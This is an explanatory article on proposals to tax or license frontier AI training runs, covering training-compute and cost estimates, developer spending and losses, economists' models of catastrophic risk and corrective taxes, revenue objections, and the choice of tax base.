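# Taxing or licensing the training of frontier AI models, and how cheap open models change the effects

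## What it costs to train a frontier model, and who pays

A training tax is a charge that rises with the computation or money a developer uses to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A training licence is a government permission that a developer must hold before starting or continuing a training run above a set size or towards a set capability. Proposals for both target frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some proponents want to slow work they consider dangerous, while others mainly want revenue for public spending or for oversight of the industry. The companies that would pay the charge spend far more than they earn, and they compete with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

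### The training run

A language model consists mostly of parameters, a very long list of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. In the first stage, called pre-training, chips process trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch the software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In the next stage, post-training, developers adjust the parameters in a similar way, using examples of good answers or problems where software can check the result, before customers use the model.

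The unit of account is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP in a training run. For pre-training there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. To work out how each parameter should change, they do about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count.)

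Pre-training a hypothetical model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the cost of training runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. They divide a run's FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. An H800, one of Nvidia's AI chips, can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Denain and Wu assume that pre-training reaches 15 to 35 per cent of that maximum. They put rent at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 per cent and $2, the hypothetical run takes about 67 million chip-hours and costs about $135 million. It costs $72 million at 35 per cent and $1.50, and $337 million at 15 per cent and $3.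 Two developers could therefore do the same number of operations and pay bills that differ almost fivefold, so a charge on compute is not equivalent to a charge on cost.

### What a leading run costs in 2026

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders estimate it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database of models to chart the record cost over time. As of July 2026, the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023 and up from under a million a decade ago. These estimates are in 2023 dollars, include hardware wear and energy use during the run, and are highly uncertain.

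That figure excludes staff, who are a substantial part of the cost. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI put hardware at 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a model, research staff at 29 to 49 per cent, and energy at only 2 to 6 per cent. A levy on electricity alone would therefore have to be very large before a developer noticed it. Epoch AI also extrapolated that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. On Poleg's series, they had not reached that level by mid-2026.

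### Where the rest of the computing power goes

A few hundred million dollars is small compared with developers' total spending on computing. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

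That money buys computing power for final training runs, research, and inference. Final training runs produce the models that the developer releases. Research covers smaller trial runs, the generation of artificial training data, tests of ideas that mostly fail, and whole models that are never released. Inference is the computation that answers customers' queries. Accountants usually group final runs and research together as research and development (R&D), so the cost of "training" in a company's accounts can be ten times the cost of its final training runs.

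The most recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Separating spending on final training runs from spending on research requires older figures from other companies. Denain and Wu separated the two for OpenAI and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

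| Developer and period | R&D compute | Final runs as share of R&D compute | Serving customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
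| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | – | under a third | Downing |

The estimates of the final runs' share of spending are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without its video models, the share drops to about 12 per cent, though that figure is probably too low. The shares are also measured in dollars, and they would be somewhat larger in FLOP because research keeps chips less busy than a final run does. Still, three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their R&D compute budgets on something other than the final training runs for their released models.

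If Anthropic resembles OpenAI in 2024, which is a guess, final training runs took about a tenth of the roughly two-thirds of its compute that went to R&D, or 6 to 7 per cent of the total. That comes to around $600 million for the first half of 2026, which is broadly consistent with Poleg's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single record run.

A tax on final training runs alone would miss the research, which accounts for most of the spending that makes a better model possible. A follower may be able to skip that research. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

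### Fixed costs and running costs

R&D compute is a fixed cost because the developer pays the same whether the finished model answers one query or a trillion. It is also a sunk cost, because the developer can't recover the money spent on chip-hours if the model disappoints. The owner of the chips can still rent out spare capacity, as SpaceX now does to Anthropic and Google.

Serving a model, also called inference, is a running cost that rises with use, because every answer takes up chip time. Epoch AI estimated that inference cost OpenAI $4 billion over the period when GPT-5 was its leading model, with another $1 billion for staff and $0.5 billion for sales and marketing. But serving can also involve upfront costs. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Bloomberg that both training and serving involve a "really big upfront cost", as R&D World reported. A company that signs for years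 of data-centre capacity owes the money however many customers it gets.

The distinction matters for prices. Once a model exists, its developer does better to sell at any price above running cost than not to sell at all, because the training money has gone in either case. But a developer that expected such prices from the first day would never have started the run. To make the investment worthwhile it needs, roughly,

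(price − running cost) × monthly sales × months on sale ≥ fixed cost

where price and running cost are per unit of output, and "months on sale" counts only the months in which the developer can hold its price above running cost.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its inference spending at $2.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's own projections. That left $1.8 billion towards $4.1 billion of R&D compute. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 27 months to recover one year's R&D compute spending, before paying any researchers. Revenue then rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, several times the total for 2025, but compute spending grew too. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts it at 58 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

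A frontier model loses value quickly after it is trained. The Washington think tank CNAS calculated, from the trends of a few years ago, that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $300 million to train would cost a later developer about $75 million to match after a year. Customers can avoid paying even that by using open-weight models, which trail the frontier by months.

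### Who covers the gap

Customers pay for part of this, and investors pay for most of the rest. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, Rubio-Licht (2026) attributes the loss largely to computing, but compute cost just under $10 billion and revenue was $17 billion, so other charges must account for the loss.

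Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of the total spent before the end of 2030. Its customers have not committed to comparable spending. They mostly pay by use, and much of the revenue is not covered by long-term contracts.

Suppliers and cloud companies also carry some of the risk. The chip designer Broadcom is backstopping the $63 billion deal in Dina's headline. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean that even these companies could no longer fund construction from current earnings. A training tax would therefore fall on a business whose backers are betting on sales several years away. It would raise the fixed cost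 without changing the cost of answering a query.

### Why computing power attracts regulators

Governments worry about what a model can do, such as break into computer networks unaided, but they cannot observe this before the model exists. Computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of a model, algorithms and data, which can be copied at almost no cost. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on the use of computing power in regulation, observes that developers have reached higher capabilities through ever larger training runs, and that many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, help attackers as well as defenders. It treats the size of a run as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other measures.

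A developer can also estimate compute before the run starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards against chips, invoices and electricity. Even Anthropic, which a tax would hit, described compute in September 2026 as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

A few companies, led by Nvidia, design nearly all the chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces and, according to Epoch AI, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

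A register of chips would cover a great deal of computing unrelated to frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories within Google and Meta) probably used less than half. Developers can also use the same chips both to train models and to serve customers, so taxing only training requires knowing how the chips were used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses this by listing the allocation of compute as one of three things that developers should measure and report.

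Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. At that time, total training compute tracked capability fairly well. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training, synthetic data and training on the outputs of stronger models, and the usual counts often leave out the compute this takes. The existing legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are therefore less reliable guides to capability.

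### The question

Judging a tax or a licence requires two terms from economics. An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that whoever causes it does not pay, such as the damage to a hospital when criminals use a model to break into its systems. Rent is profit above what was needed to make an investment happen. A tax that takes only rent does not change the decision to train, but one that takes more will stop some runs. Cheap open models reduce the rent available to tax, because they shorten the time in which a developer can charge more for its model than the model costs to run.

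If governments tax or license frontier training, how much will training decline, and how much will move to another country?

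## The reasons for taxing training, and the economists' objections

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI. A tax can charge developers for harm so that they cause less of it, move some of the gains to people harmed by AI, and pay for oversight. The same tax can serve one of these aims well and another badly. For example, a tax high enough to stop all frontier training would satisfy people who fear frontier models, but it would raise no money for redistribution or oversight.

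Much of the political activity in 2026 concerns the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a narrower tax, and Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* reports that he has specified how the government would spend the proceeds. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argues that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees for data centres to a tax on robotaxis.

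Little of this requires a tax on training. Someone who wants the public to share in AI profits can tax profits, shares or sales, and has little reason to care how many operations went into a model. The argument for taxing training in particular is mostly about harm. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing close to the customer when harm grows with use, as it does with electricity demand. They would tax further upstream when production itself creates a danger that is hard to reverse, and their example is the unrestricted availability of a frontier model without safeguards.

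### Growth against disaster

Two economic models support the corrective argument, though neither deals with training runs as such.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use a technology that makes it richer and might kill everyone. In his simpler model, each year of advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

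δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the cost of one more year in expected lives lost, and the right side is the extra growth. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v starts at about 6.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar. Suppose AI brings 10 per cent annual growth and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society should then stop when v reaches 10. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this log utility), that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If well-being instead has a ceiling that people approach as they get richer, then with a standard risk-aversion coefficient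 of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Society should never start if the annual risk is 2 per cent, because 2 per cent times the starting v of 6 is already more than 10 per cent. Jones says the 1 and 2 per cent figures are "completely made up".

In Jones's second model, society faces a single gamble when it adopts the technology. He calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, so he doesn't have to guess the annual risk.

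| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For the two lower rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because years of life gained and years of life lost are measured in the same units. Jones leaves out spending on safety, which could make it worth waiting until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

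Jones doesn't discuss taxes, but the planner in his model takes everyone's lives into account, while a developer deciding whether to start a training run considers its own revenue and costs. Even a developer whose staff worry about extinction has reason to go ahead with training too often, because it collects the revenue and would bear only a tiny part of the loss from extinction.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) derive a tax in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will happen.

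The best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot go back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Adoption is slower for the faster-growing technology because the damage grows along with the capability, while most of the benefit lies far enough in the future that a short delay loses little of it.

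Firms left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedy is a tax on using the technology, which in words is:

tax = chance of disaster in the coming year × chance that the sector is stuck × present value of the damage to others

In their illustrative example, the chance of a disaster in the first year is 20 per cent times 5 per cent, or 1 per cent, and half of that is 0.5 per cent. For a sector where the damage would be four times output and the firms would bear half of it, the tax comes to 71 per cent of the sector's output at 2.6 per cent growth and a 4 per cent discount rate. If growth is 1.2 percentage points higher, at 3.8 per cent, the tax comes to five times output, which is in effect a ban because no firm would pay it.

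This result is also hard to apply to training because a tax on training is nearly uniform across uses. The developer pays before anyone knows whether customers will use the model to schedule hospital shifts or to write malware. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rate for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. If the most harmful uses are also the ones where adopters risk least themselves, a uniform tax holds back the wrong firms. Their example is disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy and profitable for a social media platform. Their alternative is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and they find that combining such a ban with a tax works better than either alone.

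The case for delay also depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives with time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harm by using AI. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Each assumption seems right for some harms. Teachers learn how chatbots affect homework when schools use them, and schools can reverse that decision. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back, so Gans's argument is weaker for open-weight models.

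### What the rate would be

A tax set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. For a single training run the derivation is short. Without a tax, the developer trains if

expected earnings > cost of the run

Society as a whole gains from the run only if

expected earnings + benefits to others > cost of the run + added probability of disaster × loss to others

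Leaving the benefits to others aside for now, the two conditions become the same if the developer pays

charge = added probability of disaster × loss to others

This has the same structure as Acemoglu and Lensman's tax. The probability here is the difference in risk between a world with the training run and a world without it, not the total risk from AI.

Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The table compares the charge with the $135 million cost of the hypothetical run described earlier.

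| Added probability of disaster | Charge for the run | Charge relative to the cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $10 million | 7% |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 7 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | 74 times |

The tax ranges from a nuisance at the top of the table to an effective ban at the bottom. Nobody can currently tell whether a model that doesn't exist yet has a one in ten million or a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might address, but describe its probability and size as inherently speculative.

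Surveys of experts don't settle the matter either. Acemoglu and Lensman cite one in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was about 10 per cent. If that risk came entirely from training over the next ten years, and developers carried out 20 frontier runs a year, the average run would add one chance in 2,000, and the charge for it would be $50 billion. But the 20 runs and the ten years are invented, and the respondents weren't thinking about individual runs.

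The loss is just as hard to estimate. Jones values a 40-year-old American's life at around $10 million. If that value is applied to every American, the loss of the US population alone comes to about $3,400 trillion, which would multiply every charge in the table by 34.

Faivre and Cen respond to the information problem by arguing that governments can set the rate below their best estimate of the harm, which limits the damage to useful activity and still raises money. Someone who is confident that a frontier run adds at least one chance in ten million has a case for a $10 million charge, whatever the true figure is. But a developer planning such a run would hardly notice the charge, which is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

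Even with a good estimate of the average risk, a flat rate per FLOP would misprice individual runs. The rate is correct only if danger rises in proportion to compute, but much of the harm plausibly comes from the first run to reach a new capability, such as breaking into a power grid unaided. Once a model can do this, thieves can steal it, and competitors know that the capability is possible and roughly how to achieve it. A tenth developer reaching the same level adds much less danger.

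Suppose the first training run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, and each of the next nine adds a 1 in 10 million chance. The first run then does $1 billion of expected harm, and the others do $10 million each. If all ten runs are the same size, a flat tax that collects the total expected harm charges each run $109 million. The leader would pay about a ninth of the expected harm it causes and the followers almost eleven times theirs, so the tax would weaken the leader's competitors more than the leader.

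Followers might also be more dangerous than this example assumes. A follower that removes the safeguards or publishes the parameters could add more risk than the leader did, with a fraction of the compute. The leader also adds less risk if a rival would have trained a similar model four months later anyway, because stopping the leader then delays the risk by only four months. The right charge therefore depends on who else is close to the frontier and what they would do with the model, neither of which can be determined from the number of operations used in training.

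### The revenue case and its critics

Economists who write about taxes mostly think of them as a way to raise money, and on that basis many dislike taxing compute. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give the most careful version of the argument. They want to know what governments should tax if AI takes over work that people now do for wages, since wages are the main source of revenue in rich countries. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, according to an editor's note on Korinek's *Future tax policy*, a plainer summary of the research.)

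The economists start from a result known as production efficiency, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It says that a government that needs money should tax what consumers buy, not the inputs used to produce it. Suppose a firm can complete a task for $90 with AI or for $100 with clerks. A 20 per cent tax on the AI raises its cost to $108, so the firm uses the clerks. The customer gets the same product, but the economy uses $10 more of resources and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would have raised money whichever method the firm used, and the firm would still have chosen AI because it was cheaper.

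Korinek and Lockwood class a compute tax as a tax on reproducible capital, meaning machinery that firms can build more of if it is profitable. Such a tax cuts into the normal return on capital that investors require, whereas a tax on rent, the profit above that return, would not. A developer that expects to earn $320 million from a $300 million training run would cancel it if a 10 per cent tax raised the cost to $330 million, but would go ahead if the government instead took half of the $20 million surplus.

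Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, labour matters less and less but people still consume most of what the economy produces, and governments should rely on consumption taxes, which could include a tax on AI services sold to households. In the second, AI systems own much of the capital and use a growing share of output for purposes that no consumption tax reaches. A compute tax becomes a main source of revenue only in this second stage. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent. Even when they recommend compute taxes, they advise exempting AI development, which a training tax would cover.

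The economists' own framework allows one exception. In separate work, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when it is costly to compensate the losers afterwards, taxing technologies that replace workers can steer inventors towards technologies that help workers. Such a tax stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

Albrecht (2026), *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds a second standard result, due to Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, that governments should not tax capital, at least in the long run. If investors can take their money elsewhere, a tax on machines leaves fewer machines, and workers who would have used them earn less. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dispute this for a world of advanced robots, where capital may be productive without workers. According to TaxProf Blog's summary, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International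 Center for Law & Economics, replies that the usual view holds until robots have completely taken over. They disagree mainly about when, and perhaps whether, that will happen.

Albrecht also argues that the tax base is too small. Although compute spending is large in dollars, it is small compared with the whole economy, so a compute tax would need an enormous rate to pay for a basic income, and the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate. Korinek, who takes the threat to jobs seriously, agrees that the tax would raise little money.

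Ostertag (2026) makes a broader case in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The Congressional Budget Office expects US productivity to grow by 1.4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, against more than 3 per cent in many years of the 1960s, and Ostertag argues against taxing a technology that might close the gap. She also rejects the claim that AI will erode tax revenue. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income, about 57 per cent, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before revenue dropped. Historically, it has fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year. This is good evidence against the claim that the tax base is already disappearing, but weaker evidence against the worry that AI will break with the historical record.

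The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts Albrecht's point about waste but still defends the tax. He imagines a sudden loss of jobs that cuts tax revenue just as welfare spending jumps, which could set off a debt crisis. He would first introduce a 30 per cent value-added tax, a 2 per cent land tax and a 35 per cent corporate tax, but he still finds a trillion-dollar gap. He argues that a temporary tax on AI chips would help fill it, because data centres take years to move. Public finance theory gives this some support. Korinek and Lockwood find that a surprise tax on existing capital does less damage than a continuing one, because the owners have already invested. But they consider a surprise tax impractical, because investors would expect the government to repeat it. Bayesian Investor's argument is also for taxing chips in an emergency, and training is only incidental to it.

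The Tax Policy Center's objection applies to nearly every version of the tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on AI both slows AI and raises money, but can't do much of both. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spent $600 million on final training runs in the first half of 2026. If five developers each spent at that rate all year, the tax base would be $6 billion. A 10 per cent tax that reduced this spending by 5 per cent would raise $570 million, and a 200 per cent tax that reduced it by 95 per cent would raise only slightly more, $600 million.

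Either sum is about 0.002 per cent of US output. Gordon and Patel cite projections that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of output to 175 per cent by 2056, or to about 126 per cent in the most favourable AI scenario. A training tax would make no visible difference to the debt. They also expect the base of the tax to shrink as developers learn to train more efficiently. To improve the budget, they would tax capital income in general more heavily.

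Oversight is much cheaper. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates frontier models. A 2 per cent levy on the estimated cost of Anthropic's final training runs would have raised $12 million in six months. Tobacco companies already pay fees that fund part of their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. Faivre and Cen also see a political advantage in using a tax, because the US Senate can pass tax measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other regulation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

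Revenue from a training levy reaches the regulator only if the law earmarks it. But an agency that depends on that revenue loses income whenever it discourages a training run. Still, the objection that the levy raises too little doesn't apply if it is meant to pay for a few hundred inspectors.

### Which objections reach the corrective argument

The objection from production efficiency mostly doesn't apply to a tax meant to reduce harm. Diamond and Mirrlees's result concerns the least wasteful way to raise a given sum when prices already reflect the costs of production. If a training run endangers other people, its price is too low, and a tax that stops some runs corrects that error. Korinek and Lockwood list taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of their field, and say in a footnote that they set aside the use of taxes to deal with social harms and existential risk. Their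 argument is therefore not a case against a safety tax. It does limit the rate, though, because whatever a government charges beyond the harm is a tax on investment.

The points about debt and labour's share of income also have no bearing on whether training is dangerous. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks governments should consider taxing compute as "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes Johnson to reject the claim that AI is shifting income from labour to capital. But Johnson's stated purpose is to slow automation, so the objection that the tax would raise little revenue does not answer him. Albrecht more or less grants this. He accepts that a compute tax would slow AI, but he thinks slowing AI is a bad goal.

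Albrecht's strongest objection to a corrective tax is that the calculation above leaves out the benefits to others. A government that counts only the possible disaster will set the tax too high, and if a run does outsiders more good than harm, the correct policy is a subsidy. Albrecht suggests that developers and chip makers learn from each other's experience, and that general-purpose technologies such as electricity lead to inventions whose value the original producers never collect. He isn't fully convinced, because the learning in chip production may stay mostly within Nvidia and he distrusts arguments from externalities, whether they favour a tax or a subsidy. Jones's table shows how much the benefits could matter, since halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9 to 29 per cent when risk aversion is 2.

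Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, objects that a compute tax would make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive (PYMNTS, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground*, 2026). That is true of a tax on all computing, but a tax on only the largest general-purpose training runs would not apply to a specialised weather model, and would affect a fraud detector only if it was built on one of those runs. A high threshold also makes Albrecht's problem of definition easier, since nobody has to decide whether a chip rendering a video game counts, though a developer could still label part of a run as research. Developers might also train abroad, which counts against a corrective tax. Data centres take years to move, but that only delays the problem.

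Another objection is that a tax lets a developer keep training as long as it pays. That is the intended result for ordinary pollution, since a factory whose output is worth more than the damage it causes should keep running and pay the tax. But when the possible damage is a catastrophe, this works only if the price is about right, and the plausible prices differ by a factor of a thousand.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a further weakness that would remain even if the regulator had a good estimate. In their model, a developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic. In an earlier version (2025), they explain why neither obvious kind of tax solves this problem. If the government charges for damage after it happens, a developer that expects little damage expects to pay little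 and releases too readily. If the government charges in advance, based on society's estimate of the damage, it can correct the final decision to release. But an optimistic developer expects test results to lower that estimate, so it may experiment on the public too much.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should decide directly, requiring a limited trial where the risk is uncertain and then approving or withdrawing the model based on the results. Joshua Gans, in later work that they discuss, finds that taxes set in advance can reach the best outcome, but in a setting without hidden differences in developers' beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that society can reverse an early release, and they study the release of a finished model, whereas a regulator deciding on a training run has no model to test yet.

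## How a tax on training would be designed

A tax authority, like a regulator deciding whether to approve a training run, has no model to test yet. It can tax what goes into the model, or wait and tax what the developer sells. A developer can often avoid a badly chosen tax without training any less.

### What to measure

| Tax base | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in one training run | Any single large run | Small experiments, which make up most research |
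| Training data × parameters | Pre-training | Most post-training |
| All research compute | Final runs, experiments, artificial data | Research that the developer records as something else |
| Chips | Everyone who buys advanced chips | Chips bought before the tax began |
| Electricity | Every large data centre | Nearly all of the cost of training |
| Tokens sold | Paid use of a model | Training, and models that customers run themselves |

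The number of operations in a single training run is the easiest tax base to define, but final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A tax on all research computing would cover the other nine-tenths, but developers would dispute what counts as research. A tax on chips avoids that dispute because it applies to every buyer, including the many who never train a frontier model.

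*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a 10 per cent rate, each dollar of tokens sold would raise ten cents. The customer's country would collect the tax even if the data centre was elsewhere, so countries without an AI industry would get a share of the revenue. Sales between businesses would be exempt, to avoid discouraging development.

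They also explain why they prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations. If a developer improves its software so that a model writes the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, the tokens still replace as much human work as before, but a tax on operations raises half as much revenue, while a tax on tokens raises the same amount.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to replace the revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers. The tax applies when a model is used, which is too late for someone worried about training, and it discourages a training run only by lowering what the developer expects to earn afterwards. It also leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, a gap that Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

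A government that taxes training directly must charge either a fixed amount per computing operation or a percentage of what the developer spends. If new chips halve the price of an operation, a fixed charge that used to add 10 per cent to the cost of a training run will add 20 per cent. A percentage tax avoids this, but a developer that rents chips at a lower price pays less tax for training the same model.

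### Who pays, and when

The developer is the obvious choice to pay the tax, but the company that owns the chips is often better placed to measure the computing used. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the developer's token count and report the tax due, and these companies could do the same for training. This works less well for Google, which trains on its own machines, because no other company has a record of the computing used.

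A tax on training could be collected in two stages, with a provisional payment before the run and a final bill after it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission (not the 2024 paper of the same name), recommends the same timetable for notifying the regulator. It says that developers typically settle how much compute a run will get three to four weeks before it starts, and that they should give notice then and again when training ends. If the tax were due only when a model was released, developers would pay nothing on models they kept for themselves.

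### Data times parameters

A formula for a data tax, published in 2023, is unusual in giving actual rates. Its purpose was to make very large general models expensive without touching medical imaging or genomics, which can also use huge datasets. In its simplest version:

fee = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − exemption (or zero, if that is negative)

tax = fee for the model after training − fee for the model before training

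The rate varies with the type of data, since an image takes up far more bytes than a sentence. The proposal bases the rate for text on a chosen tax of $1 billion for a model of ChatGPT's size, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. With no exemption, the rate is 1.27 × 10^-16 dollars per parameter per byte. At that rate, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

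The $1 billion, about 200 times what the run cost, was an illustration and was not based on an estimate of harm. At four bytes per token, the tax on the hypothetical run of 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would be $5.1 billion, about 38 times the run's cost of $135 million. That is the right corrective charge if the run adds about one chance in 20,000 of a $100 trillion loss.

The tax in this example also depends heavily on whether the text is measured before or after filtering. OpenAI's description of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model behind those figures, puts the web text at 45 terabytes before filtering and 570 gigabytes after. At the same rate, a tax on the filtered text would be about $13 million instead of $1 billion.

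Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for pre-training, a tax on parameters multiplied by dataset size is close to a tax on operations. In post-training, a model may make thousands of attempts at each of a small set of problems. The tax would then be low relative to the computation, because it is based on the small dataset. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count all of a model's parameters or only the active ones.

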